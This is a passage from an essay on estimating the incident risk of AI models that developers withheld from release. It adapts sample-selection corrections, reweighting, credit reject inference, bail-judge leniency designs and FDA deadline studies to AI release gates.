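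| 10% | −1.75 × ρσ | +0.19 × ρσ |

The correction is largest for models that developers unexpectedly stopped. If a model looked 95% certain to pass and the developer stopped it anyway, somebody probably knew something that is missing from the recorded features. With ρσ at 0.6, such a model would typically cause 17 times as many incidents as predicted from its features.

Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, set out the usual two-step procedure. In the first step, the analyst takes every candidate, released or not, and fits a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict release from *z*. This gives each candidate a value of *t* and so an inverse Mills ratio. In the second step, the analyst takes only the released models and regresses *y* on *x* and the inverse Mills ratio. The coefficient on the ratio is an estimate of −ρσ. Putting that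 estimate into the formula for withheld models gives the prediction. (Software can also estimate both equations at once, which is more precise. Heckman's 1976 paper recommended the two steps for exploratory work partly because they cost $15 in computer time, against $700.)

### A gate that releases 70% of candidates

Suppose an analyst knows only the developer's decisions about the candidates, as in the invented year, so each candidate has a 70% chance of release. Suppose also that σ is 1, so about two thirds of candidates have incident rates within a factor of ten of the middle one. At 70%, *t* is 0.524 and φ(*t*) is 0.348. The average *y* of released models is then 0.50ρ below the average for all candidates (0.348/0.70 = 0.50), and the average for withheld models is 1.16ρ above it (0.348/0.30 = 1.16). The two groups differ by 1.66ρ.

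| Correlation ρ | Difference in average *y* | Typical withheld model compared with typical released one | Ratio of mean incident rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2 times as risky | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 10 times | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 31 times | 36 |

The last column compares ordinary averages of the incident rates, which a few very dangerous models can dominate. This comparison matters more for estimating total harm, and here the result is much the same.

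These multiples also depend on σ. If candidates differed less, with a σ of 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 would make withheld models about 3 times as risky instead of 10. The released models give some evidence about σ but almost none about ρ, unless the analyst has information from outside the risk equation.

### Why the data barely determine the correlation

That help normally comes from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some factor affects whether a model is released but not how risky it is. Suppose that a developer normally releases 90% of a certain kind of candidate, but that a shortage of computing power forces it to be choosier for a time, and it releases only the 50% that worry it least. The inverse Mills ratio is 0.195 for the normal period and 0.798 for the shortage. If the models released during the shortage have an average *y* that is 0.36 lower, meaning that they typically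 cause fewer than half as many incidents, then

ρσ = 0.36 / (0.798 − 0.195) = 0.60.

The shortage made the release criteria stricter, and the resulting fall in the risk of released models showed how well the developer's concern about a model tracks its risk. This inference is valid only if the shortage did not change the models themselves.

Without a factor that affects release but not risk, the model has to predict both from the same features. The inverse Mills ratio is then a function of features already in the risk equation, and it is nearly linear over much of its range. As the chance of release goes from 50% to 90%, the ratio stays within 0.06 of the straight line joining its two ends. With ρσ at 0.6, the analyst would have to detect a bend of at most 8% in incident rates that vary between models by factors of ten. The normality assumption fixes the shape of that bend, so in practice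 it determines the estimate.

Toomet and Henningsen show the effect with 500 artificial cases, of which 328 had observed outcomes. The true correlation was 0.7. With a valid exclusion restriction, the estimated correlation was 0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, it was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.73, so the 95% interval covered every possible correlation from −1 to 1. Even with the better estimate, the 95% interval implies a wide range of risk. With a 70% release rate and σ = 1, withheld models could be anywhere from 2.5 to 24 times as risky as released ones.

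Toomet and Henningsen again got a good estimate, still without an exclusion restriction, when they spread the recorded feature much more widely, so that some cases were almost sure to be selected and others almost sure not to be. They estimated the correlation at 0.77, with a standard error of 0.09. Cases that are almost sure to be selected need almost no correction, so the analyst can use them to estimate the risk equation for the rest. Econometricians call this "identification at infinity". A developer's weakest models might serve as such cases, but the analyst would then be extrapolating from them to far more capable models.

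Other approaches also replace one assumption with another. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) lists bounds, identification at infinity and reliance on a particular mathematical form as the main ways to proceed. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) obtains a single estimate while relaxing normality and the linearity of the selection equation, but it requires other restrictions instead.

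Normality is a doubtful assumption for AI incidents, because a few models may be far worse than the rest even on a logarithmic scale. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021), in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*, point out that analysts generally cannot test this assumption without a valid exclusion restriction, but that with one, Heckman's method usually works well even if the errors are not normal. But when Toomet and Henningsen used heavily skewed errors in a related model with two outcome equations, most of the intercept estimates differed significantly from their true values despite a valid exclusion restriction. Without the restriction, one intercept was estimated at −0.55 when the true value was zero, and its standard error of only 0.06 would have made the estimate look precise. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*,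 found that when the inverse Mills ratio closely tracks the other features, non-normal errors can cause one common estimation method to falsely indicate severe selection bias.

### Possible exclusion restrictions for AI

Shortages of computing power are a natural candidate for a variable that affects release but not risk, since they can delay or prevent a release for reasons unrelated to safety. But a shortage may also cut the time available for safety training, which would make the models riskier. Or the company may respond by releasing smaller models, which need less computing power and are probably less capable of harm. The released models would then be safer because they are smaller, and the analyst would wrongly attribute their safety to the release gate.

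A rival's launch has the opposite effect, pushing a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The obvious objection is that staff may rush the last weeks of safety work, in which case the launch has changed the model as well as the decision to release it. A rival's launch can also change who uses the model, for instance by drawing away the people most interested in misusing it. And because one launch affects every model being considered for release at the time, five releases in the same month are closer to one observation than to five.

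Commercial cancellations are a less obviously flawed choice for the release equation, because a product manager who drops a model over its running costs may know nothing about its risk. Suppose managers cancel half of the models that have passed the safety tests, more or less at random. The release rate halves, but the average risk of the remaining models doesn't change, because the cancellations did not make the safety tests any stricter. An analyst who entered the cancellations in the release equation would see a much lower release rate with no fall in risk, and would estimate ρ to be close to zero, however accurate the gate was.

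The variable used as an exclusion restriction must therefore change how much safety concern the developer tolerates, not merely how many models it releases. Cancelled models are still useful. The analyst can treat a cancelled model as one that passed the gate but has no recorded outcome, provided the cancellation had nothing to do with risk. That condition fails if managers cancelled the model partly because it kept producing embarrassing answers.

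Cook and colleagues warn that leaving a variable out of the risk equation just to have an exclusion restriction can give worse estimates than making no correction. Some researchers have used randomization to create a valid one. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that credible exclusion restrictions are hard to find and cites a study that randomly varied how hard staff tried to reach participants in a US housing experiment. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used random differences in the payment offered for answering a survey about work. They checked the results against official records covering the whole population, and their method came closer to them than the alternatives did.

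A developer could copy the idea by randomly choosing which candidate models face a slightly stricter pass mark, provided that even the more lenient mark is safe enough. The results would be informative about models near the pass mark, but much less so about models that would fail both marks.

### Reweighting when withheld models are missing from the record

The two-step procedure needs a row for every candidate, including the withheld ones, because the first step predicts who gets released. An outsider with truncated data cannot take that step. The same problem affects researchers studying publication bias, who can read only the studies that journals published. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) presents a method that works on published studies alone.

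Andrews and Kasy suppose that a study with result *x* has a probability *p*(*x*) of being published, so results with a high *p*(*x*) are overrepresented in journals. If *p*(*x*) is known, a reader can correct for this by weighting each published study by 1/*p*(*x*). Estimating *p*(*x*) is difficult without seeing any rejected studies, but repeat experiments make it possible. The method compares the first and second results of every study that somebody has repeated, whatever the second result was. If journals did not select on results, pairs in which only the first result was statistically significant would be as common as pairs in which only the second was. Any imbalance comes from selection of the first result. Using replications in economics and psychology, they estimated that journals were over 30 times more likely to publish a significant result than an insignificant one.

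A release gate produces similar pairs if the developer retests every released model on fresh questions. Suppose that of 100 released models, 80 scored well at the gate and 20 scored badly. On the retest, 12 models went from good to bad and 3 from bad to good. This implies that a model with a good score was four times (12/3) as likely to be released as one with a bad score. Counting each badly scoring release four times gives 80 good scores and 80 bad ones, so half of all candidates scored badly.

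If 10% of the releases that scored well and 30% of those that scored badly cause serious incidents, the incident rate is 14% among released models and, after correction, 20% among all candidates. The analyst calculated the corrected rate without knowing how many models the developer withheld.

The rate among withheld models alone does depend on how many were withheld. The method gives only the ratio between the release probabilities for models with good and bad scores, because halving both probabilities and doubling the number of candidates would leave the published record unchanged. If every model with a good score is released, there were 160 candidates, and all 60 withheld models scored badly, so their rate is 30%. If only half of those with good scores are released, there were 320 candidates, and the rate among the 220 withheld models is 22.7%. A register that gave only the number of refusals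 would be enough to determine this rate.

This method assumes that withheld models with bad scores resemble released models with bad scores. If staff released only the badly scoring models that had some reassuring feature the score missed, the true rate among withheld models is higher than 30%. The method also becomes unreliable as the chance of passing approaches zero. A released model that had a 10% chance of passing counts ten times, and one that had a 1% chance counts a hundred times, so a single unlikely release can determine the result. If models above some capability threshold have no chance of passing, the record contains no such models to reweight, a problem shared by all weighting methods.

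### How corrections perform where the truth is known

Nobody has checked a selection model against the true risk of withheld AI systems. Lenders have come closest to a fair test, because a few have granted loans they would normally refuse. They use the term "reject inference" for the general task of learning about rejected applicants from the repayment record of accepted ones.

For *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) obtained 12,208 applications to a British lender that had temporarily accepted virtually everyone to get complete data. They built a credit score from the 2,540 Scottish applications and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones. Within a year, 10.8% of borrowers in the best fifth and 55.1% in the worst fifth had their accounts passed to debt collectors. They then pretended that the lender had accepted only the best fifth, built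 models on those cases and tested them on applicants from every fifth.

They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The area was 0.7842 without a correction and 0.7844 with a bivariate probit. A model built on all applicants reached 0.8048, so the correction recovered about 1% of the possible improvement. The estimated correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant at every cut-off they imposed.

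Reweighting did worse, lowering the area from 0.782 to 0.736, because the 37 accepted applicants who had looked least likely to be accepted had to stand in for 4,641 people. Only 6 of the 37, or 16%, failed to repay, compared with 39% of all rejected applicants. Applying the weights to the paper's table gives a bad rate of about 15% for the whole group. The rate was 10.8% among accepted applicants and 33.4% in truth, so the correction closed less than a fifth of the gap. This is the most worrying result for anyone estimating the risk of withheld models, since they want to know the overall rate.

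Testing a model only on accepted applicants can also make it look more accurate than it is. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, an earlier study of the same lender's data, Crook and Banasik (2002) used the lender's own, more lenient cut-off. A model built on accepted applicants correctly classified 76.2% of other accepted applicants, but only 70.8% of a sample of all applicants. A developer could likewise overestimate the accuracy of its risk predictions if it checks them only against released models.

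Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a smaller but cleaner sample. Monedo, an online lender where several of them had worked, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants fell behind at any acceptance rate in that range, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have done so, about twice the rate among accepted applicants.

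Heckman-type corrections gave mixed results on these loans. Ignoring the rejected applicants gave an area of 0.798. A bivariate probit gave 0.744, partly because such a simple model handled 2,409 features poorly. The best two-step version, which used a modern machine-learning method for the risk equation, reached 0.803. Kozodoi and colleagues got 0.817 with their own method, which adds guessed outcomes only for rejected applicants who are similar enough to accepted ones. Assuming every rejected applicant was a bad risk gave the worst result, 0.668.

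The results were probably weak because both lenders decided largely by formula. If a lender applies a scoring rule exactly and the analyst has all its inputs, the decision contains no hidden information, so ρ is zero and Heckman's method has nothing to correct. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, Heckman's method beat their own method only when the lender overrode more than 20% of the score's decisions using a feature that the analyst could not see. AI companies leave much more to the judgement of a few senior people, so there might be more hidden information to correct for, especially when the analyst is an outsider.

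A test from outside lending is less encouraging, because hidden selection was clearly present. Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, studied a college entrance exam in Michigan. About 64% of students took the exam before the state made it compulsory in 2007, and 99% took it afterwards. They applied eight correction methods to the incomplete scores from before the change and compared the results with the nearly complete scores from after it. Their exclusion restrictions were the distance to the nearest test centre and bad weather just before the exam.

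No correction consistently beat an ordinary regression that ignored selection. The normal model without an exclusion restriction usually did worst, and its correction term was almost a linear combination of the other variables. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) had advised researchers to check for this overlap and, where they find it, to prefer the uncorrected regression among the simple methods. More detailed information about the students improved most of the methods, which is a reason to record more about each candidate model when deciding whether to release it.

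Garlick and Hyman judged the methods by how well they estimated differences between groups of students and left out the intercept, which sets the overall level. The credit studies mostly judged them by ranking. A method that does well at either task could still estimate the overall level of risk badly, and one that does badly could estimate it fairly well. Banasik and Crook found that knowing what share of all applicants would repay was enough to achieve about two thirds of the possible gain in correct classifications. Lenders can sometimes learn that share by accepting everyone for a month, but an AI developer can hardly do the same.

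A method from Kozodoi and colleagues may transfer better. To evaluate a credit score, they used an older score to estimate each rejected applicant's probability of default. They then repeatedly drew random outcomes from those probabilities, evaluated the new score on accepted and rejected applicants together, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in their estimate of the score's area under the ROC curve from 0.123 to 0.011. In simulations, the method did better than ignoring the rejected applicants, even when the older score was badly wrong. A developer could use its gate scores in the same way to evaluate a new safety test on all 20 of its candidates, although any errors in those scores would carry over to the results.

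### Trying a range of correlations

When no exclusion restriction is credible, Cook and colleagues recommend treating the correlation ρ as unknown. The analyst fixes ρ at a plausible value, fits the rest of the model, and repeats this for other values to see how the answer changes. The value of ρ that fits the data best is not a reliable estimate, because without an exclusion restriction the fit mainly reflects the normality assumption.

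Suppose that a regulator would consider releasing the withheld models only if they are typically no more than five times as risky as the released ones. With a 70% release rate and σ at 1, the breakdown value is

ρ = log₁₀(5) / 1.66 = 0.42.

The analyst then has to ask whether the developer's concern could be more strongly correlated with risk than that. The earlier example of 20 candidates assumed a correlation of 0.7 between gate scores and incident rates. If the developer used those scores alone to decide which models to withhold, the withheld models would be about 14 times as risky, far over the limit. To stay under the limit, a developer would again have to concede that its gate predicts risk poorly. The range of correlations should also include negative values for a harm such as prompt injection, where Mythos Preview did better than the model on sale.

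The spread σ must also be corrected for selection. Field data measure the spread among released models, which is narrower than the spread among all candidates because the gate stops the riskiest ones. If the standard deviation among released models is 1, the standard deviation among all candidates is higher, and it rises with the correlation ρ. The correction makes almost no difference at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.6, the typical withheld model is about 13 times as risky instead of 10, and at 0.9 it is 87 times as risky instead of 31. The estimates are therefore least certain at the high end of the range, which is the part a regulator most needs to know.

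With only a few dozen models, fixing ρ rather than estimating it is almost necessary. Toomet and Henningsen estimated ρ with a standard error of 0.15 from 500 artificial cases, with a perfect exclusion restriction and perfectly normal errors. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 20 cases the standard error would be about 0.76, which is no better than having no exclusion restriction at all.

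If all six withheld models scored worse than all 14 released ones, the score separates the two groups completely, and the probit release equation has no finite solution. The software will either fail or report that every release was nearly certain, which removes the correction. Each added feature makes complete separation more likely, even if it is unrelated to the release decision, and 19 features can perfectly separate almost any 20 candidates. A release gate applied exactly as written produces the same separation with any number of candidates.

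So an analyst with 20 candidates can realistically use the field data to estimate only the average and spread of *y* among the released models, and has to assume a value for ρ. With 14 released models and a standard deviation of 1, even the average has a 95% interval that extends by a factor of nearly four in each direction, before accounting for the gate.

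## Comparing strict gates with lenient ones

A single gate provides very little information about ρ, but several gates of different strictness can provide more. If comparable candidates go through them, the lenient gates will release some models of the kind that the strict ones stop. The incident record of those models is evidence about the ones that the strict gates refused.

Economists call this a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains that experts such as bail judges, patent examiners and loan officers often agree on clear cases but differ systematically on close ones. Cases are often assigned to these experts almost at random. When they are, the experts' caseloads start out alike, and later differences between the caseloads come from the experts' decisions.

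### Three gates and one pool of candidates

Suppose we randomly assign each model in a large pool of candidates to one of three gates, and every released model gets the same exposure. As before, a dangerous model is one that would cause a serious incident if given that exposure.

| Gate | Share released | Dangerous share of released models | Dangerous released models as a share of all candidates |
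|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Middle | 75% | 8% | 6.0% |
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 9.0% |

The middle gate releases an extra 15% of the candidates, and dangerous models in use rise by 2.4% of the candidates, so 16% of the extra models are dangerous. The lenient gate releases a further 15%, of which 20% are dangerous. The 16% and 20% figures assume that each gate releases everything a stricter one would, which is the one-way assumption behind the trimming bounds. In total, the lenient gate releases three quarters of the models that the strict gate refused, and 18% of those are dangerous, three times the rate among the models that the strict gate released.

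The remaining tenth of the candidates passed none of the gates. The rate for all candidates is 9% if none of these is dangerous and 19% if all of them are. The strict gate's record alone would have given a range of 3.6% to 43.6%.

An analyst who wants one number has to extend the trend. The incident rate rises by 2 points for every 15 points of extra release, so a straight line reaches 11.3% when a gate releases everything. Subtracting the strict gate's own releases gives the rate among the models it stopped:

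(0.113 − 0.60 × 0.06) / 0.40 = 19.3%.

### Using lenient judges to test a new rule

Researchers first used differences in leniency for a more limited purpose, to test whether a computer's predictions would improve on judges' bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because the courts have recorded how they behaved, and ranks them by predicted risk. The analyst then removes the riskiest from the list until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares how the remaining defendants behaved with how those released by the stricter judge did.

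A developer could do the same with a new safety test. Suppose the lenient gate reviews 100 candidates and releases 90, of which 9 cause incidents. The developer runs the new test on stored copies of the 90 and removes the 30 with the worst results. If 7 of the 9 dangerous models are among those 30, 2 of the remaining 60 are dangerous, or 3.3%. The strict gate also released 60% of its candidates, but 6% of those were dangerous, so the lenient gate combined with the new test would do better than the strict gate.

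Contraction doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes. But it evaluates the new test combined with the lenient gate, because the ten models that the lenient gate stopped are still excluded. The new test alone might let some of them through. Like any release record, the lenient gate's record can be used only to test a stricter rule.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) went further in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Using New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, they simulated a policy in which an algorithm ranked all defendants and chose whom to release. Some of the defendants it chose had actually been jailed, so the simulation gave them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates.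 Both figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, which is doubtful if judges noticed things the records leave out. The contraction comparison, which doesn't need that assumption, also favoured the algorithm.

The study also found that strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest after those whom lenient judges jailed. If AI developers' gates differ in the same way, a strict gate's additional refusals may include many harmless models, and the one-way assumption will fail.

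### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To measure racial discrimination in bail decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed the average risk of all defendants of each race, including those in jail. Their *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020) describes the simplest case, a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the defendants she releases are representative of all defendants, and their misconduct rate is close to the rate for the whole population. If no such judge exists, the analyst can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

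Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied this to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. The judges released 73.0% of defendants overall, 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, about 26.6% of white and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The table gives the estimated misconduct rates for all defendants, released or not, under three ways of extending the trend. Its last two columns are calculated from those estimates and the release rates for white and Black defendants.

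| Trend | All white defendants | All Black defendants | Implied for jailed white defendants | Implied for jailed Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 58% | 55% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 49% | 53% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 61% | 67% |

A local linear fit gives most weight to the judges nearest the point of interest, here the most lenient ones. The three estimates for all white defendants lie within 3 points of one another, but those for jailed white defendants differ by about 12. The estimates are the same for released defendants, so the entire difference comes from the jailed minority. Estimates for withheld models should likewise differ more than estimates for all models.

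The extrapolation still adds a lot of information. Without it, the bounds were 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. Lenient judges help even without extrapolation, because the bounds are half as wide for judges who release 90% of defendants as for judges who release 80%.

This comparison depends on how cases reach judges. New York assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so police and lawyers can hardly predict who will be on duty. However, judges can ask for particular shifts, and some courtrooms get riskier defendants than others. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared judges within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year, and checked whether lenient judges still got different kinds of defendants. Taken together, the defendants' recorded features did not significantly predict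 the judge's leniency, although the result for Black defendants was fairly close to significant (p = 0.101).

The judge must also affect misconduct only through the decision to release, which is the exclusion restriction again. This is plausible for bail judges, who handle just one decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that it would fail for patent examiners who also advised firms. Meeting this restriction is a serious problem for AI developers, whose safety staff often improve a model as well as rule on its release.

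Arnold and colleagues also checked the extrapolation itself. They used the records of released defendants to calculate a predicted misconduct rate for every defendant, jailed or not. They then set aside the predictions for jailed defendants, extended the trend to a 100% release rate, and compared the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. All three trends came close. The 95% interval from the local linear fit included the true figure for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. A developer could repeat this check with gate scores, which it has for every candidate. The check covers only the part of risk that the recorded features predict, so the rest of the risk could still follow a different curve.

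The same technique can estimate how well a new safety test works across all candidates. Suppose models that pass the new test but still cause an incident make up 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0% of releases at the strict, middle and lenient gates. Extending a straight line to full release gives 2.3%. Since 11.3% of all candidates are dangerous on the same assumption, the test misses 2.3/11.3, or about 21%, of the dangerous ones. Using only the strict gate's releases would have given 1.0/6, or 17%. Arnold and colleagues used this kind of calculation to study an algorithm that recommended whom to release on bail.

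### How a curve changes the answer

The points for the three invented gates lie exactly on a straight line, so fitting a quadratic curve to them gives the same line. The data show no sign of a bend, but one could still begin beyond the 90% gate. Each row of the next table fits the three observed rates perfectly.

| The tenth that the lenient gate stopped | Dangerous share of that tenth | Rate for all candidates | Rate among the strict gate's refusals |
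|---|---|---|---|
| No riskier than the models it released | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| On the straight line | 23.3% | 11.3% | 19.3% |
| Half of them dangerous | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| All of them dangerous | 100% | 19% | 38.5% |

The case in the third row is easy to imagine. A lenient gate that stops only the most alarming models may be stopping a few that are far more dangerous than any released model, and we couldn't predict this from the trend among released models.

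Arnold and colleagues describe a simple model that explains when a straight line is reasonable. Let μ be the rate for all cases and *k* a judge's release rate. Let λ measure the judge's skill, as the difference in risk between the cases that the judge considers worst and best. If risk rises steadily along the judge's ranking, the rate among released cases is

μ + ½λ(*k* − 1).

When lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, their results follow a straight line that reaches μ at *k* = 1. When skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the results follow a quadratic curve. Equal skill seems unlikely among AI developers. A company that sets a strict gate because it cares more about safety probably also spends more on tests, which would make it better at spotting dangerous models.

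In the example, the straight line gives a λ of 26.7 points at every gate. It also gives an incident rate of zero for a gate that releases 15% of candidates and an impossible negative rate for any stricter gate. The true relationship must therefore bend somewhere below the 60% gate, so there is no strong reason to assume it stays straight above the 90% gate.

The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the lenient gate's rate were 11% instead of 10%, which is about one more incident in 90 releases, a quadratic curve through the three points would give a rate of 13.6% at full release and 24.9% among the strict gate's refusals. If the lenient gate's rate were 9%, those estimates would be 9.1% and 13.8%.

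With 100 candidates at each gate, the 95% interval for the straight-line estimate of 11.3% runs from about 3% to 19%. Allowing for a quadratic curve more than doubles the standard error, from 4.1 points to 9.1. Even in New York, with hundreds of thousands of cases, fitting a quadratic curve tripled the standard error for white defendants, from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Nobody has 300 comparable frontier models, so an analyst would have to assume the amount of bend rather than estimate it.

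It is tempting to avoid curves by dividing the extra incidents by the extra releases. For the strict and lenient gates, this gives

(0.090 − 0.036) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 18%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that a formula of this type gives the rate for all cases if and only if the decision-maker's effect on the decision is uncorrelated with hidden risk among cases with the same recorded features. They consider this assumption too strong for most purposes and derive bounds for when it fails. It would normally fail for gates that select on risk, because the models the gates disagree about are riskier than the ones they all pass. The 18% is a good estimate for those disputed models but a poor one for the whole pool.

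### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval allows a different comparison, between one regulator's decisions under more and less time pressure. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. If reviewers become more lenient as a deadline approaches, the drugs they approve just before it should include some that they would otherwise have stopped.

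Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the two months before the FDA's review deadlines, and that drugs approved in those months went on to have more safety problems. They first reported that the odds of such a drug later leaving the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data, and Carpenter and his co-authors issued corrections but defended their conclusion. The 5.5 is therefore a poor number to rely on, and its wide interval would justify caution even without the dispute.

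*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger analysis, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events after approval as others (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Overall, 71 products (32%) had at least one event. Of the 123 events, only 3 were withdrawals, and the rest were new boxed warnings or safety communications.

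The 32% figure covers only approved drugs. The deadline comparison could be evidence about rejected ones, but only if time pressure made the FDA more lenient. Drugs approved near the deadline may instead have more events because difficult drugs take longest to review. Downing and colleagues found about half as many events among products reviewed in under 200 days, which fits that explanation well. Hurried reviewers might also approve the same drugs they would have approved with more time, but write weaker warnings that the FDA then has to strengthen. In that case the extra events would reflect poor labelling and would not be evidence about the drugs the FDA turned down.

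A change in the deadline would make a cleaner test, because similar drugs would be reviewed under different amounts of pressure. The evidence so far makes it likely that approvals near a deadline are riskier, but it doesn't show how risky the rejected drugs were.

### Possible comparisons between AI gates

Nobody assigns AI models to release gates at random. An analyst can look for situations that approximate random assignment, but each one requires checking that the candidate models and their uses are comparable.

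Suppose one developer releases 60% of its candidates and another releases 90%. Each reviews only its own models, so the first may have a stricter gate or may build more models that should fail review. The companies also have different customers, safeguards and monitoring. If the stricter developer notices its incidents only half as often as the other does, an apparent incident rate of 6% would be 12% under the other's monitoring, so its releases could be more dangerous even if they appear safer.

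The basic check is to give every candidate from both companies the same outside test when it enters the gate, then compare the averages. This requires registers that include withheld models. With 20 candidates from each company, the comparison would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Having each company run its gate on the other's candidates would be more informative. If the two gates would pass the same share of the combined models, the difference in the companies' release rates comes from their models and is useless for a leniency design.

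The worst-case bounds can also show whether two developers' candidates differ in risk. If the first developer releases 60% of its candidates and 35% of those cause incidents, at least 21% of its candidates are dangerous. If the second releases 90% and 10% of those cause incidents, at most 19% of its candidates are dangerous, even if every unreleased one is. Apart from sampling error, the two pools must differ in risk, however the gates work.

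Treating each revision of a company's rules as a separate gate would give an analyst more gates to compare, but each would have very few candidates. In a group of 20, one decision changes the gate's release rate by 5 percentage points, so its measured leniency partly reflects the particular models under study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this brings back some of the selection bias the design was meant to remove. They address this by leaving each case out when calculating its decision-maker's leniency.

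**Open-weight releases.** Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. This may put models into use that another company would have withheld or kept behind safeguards. But users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody has a complete record of how much they use it. Open release is also a different action from offering a model through a monitored service. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on rare losses under selective labels, stresses that applying results to a different action or population requires a separate argument.

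To see how much filters matter for a single model, the analyst could compare incidents per hour of use across companies that host the same open-weight model, some with filters and some without. The analyst could also look at a harm that neither developer's gate screens for, such as bad legal advice. If the open-weight models have a much higher rate of that harm too, the difference probably comes from their users or general quality, and the comparison can't isolate the gate's effect.

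A developer may launch a model in one country months before launching it in another. The first country then has outcomes for a model that is still withheld in the second. But the two populations may use the model for different work and in different languages, and their reporting rules may differ. People in the second country may also reach the model early through a foreign account.

Models that launched in both countries at once can be used to check for differences between the countries and adjust for them. Suppose those models cause 4 recorded incidents per million hours in the first country and 6 in the second, and a model available only in the first country causes 10. If the ratio carries over, that model would cause 15 in the second country. A later launch there would test this prediction, but any safeguards added in between would invalidate the test. This design cannot cover models that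 their developers withheld everywhere, which are usually the ones that matter most.

When a developer relaxes a gate's threshold, the newly eligible models are ones the old rules would have stopped, so their incident rate is evidence about the models it refused earlier. But later candidates are usually more capable, and the developer may have relaxed the rule because its safeguards improved. To check for such differences, the developer can apply both versions of the rules to every candidate. If the incident rate has also changed among models that pass both versions, something other than the threshold has changed.

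Another approach compares models that scored just above and just below a fixed pass mark. They should be nearly alike, unless the developer retrained or retested models until they passed. Many more scores just above the mark than just below it, such as 12 and 2, would suggest this. Models below the mark still have no record in outside use unless the developer later lowers the mark or grants an exception. Exceptions are poor evidence because the developer had a reason for each one, so those models may differ from the others that failed.

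A promised launch date could make a developer more lenient, as a deadline might make a drug reviewer. But models approved in the final days may also have the most unresolved problems, or may have had less safety training. The analyst should find out whether the company set the date before it had any test results, and compare the scores that rushed and unhurried models had when they entered the gate. The developer could also fully review the rushed models afterwards, using reviewers who don't know the original decision or any later incidents. If all the rushed models would pass again, the deadline did not loosen the gate, and the analyst can learn little about withheld models from their incidents.

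A company could set up a better comparison in advance by having two panels rule separately on every candidate model and letting a lottery decide whenever they disagreed. This would be defensible only for models whose possible harms were limited and reversible. If the panels released 60% and 75% of 20 candidates a year and differed only in strictness, they would disagree about three, and the lottery would release one or two of those. If 16% of the disputed models were dangerous, the company would see an incident from them about once every four years.

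## Severe harms too rare to have been recorded

Comparing gates works only if some released models cause harm. Even a lenient gate may have no recorded incidents of the harms that developers fear most, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. An analyst then has to work out what levels of risk the absence of incidents rules out, and whether milder events can provide the missing evidence.

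### The rule of three

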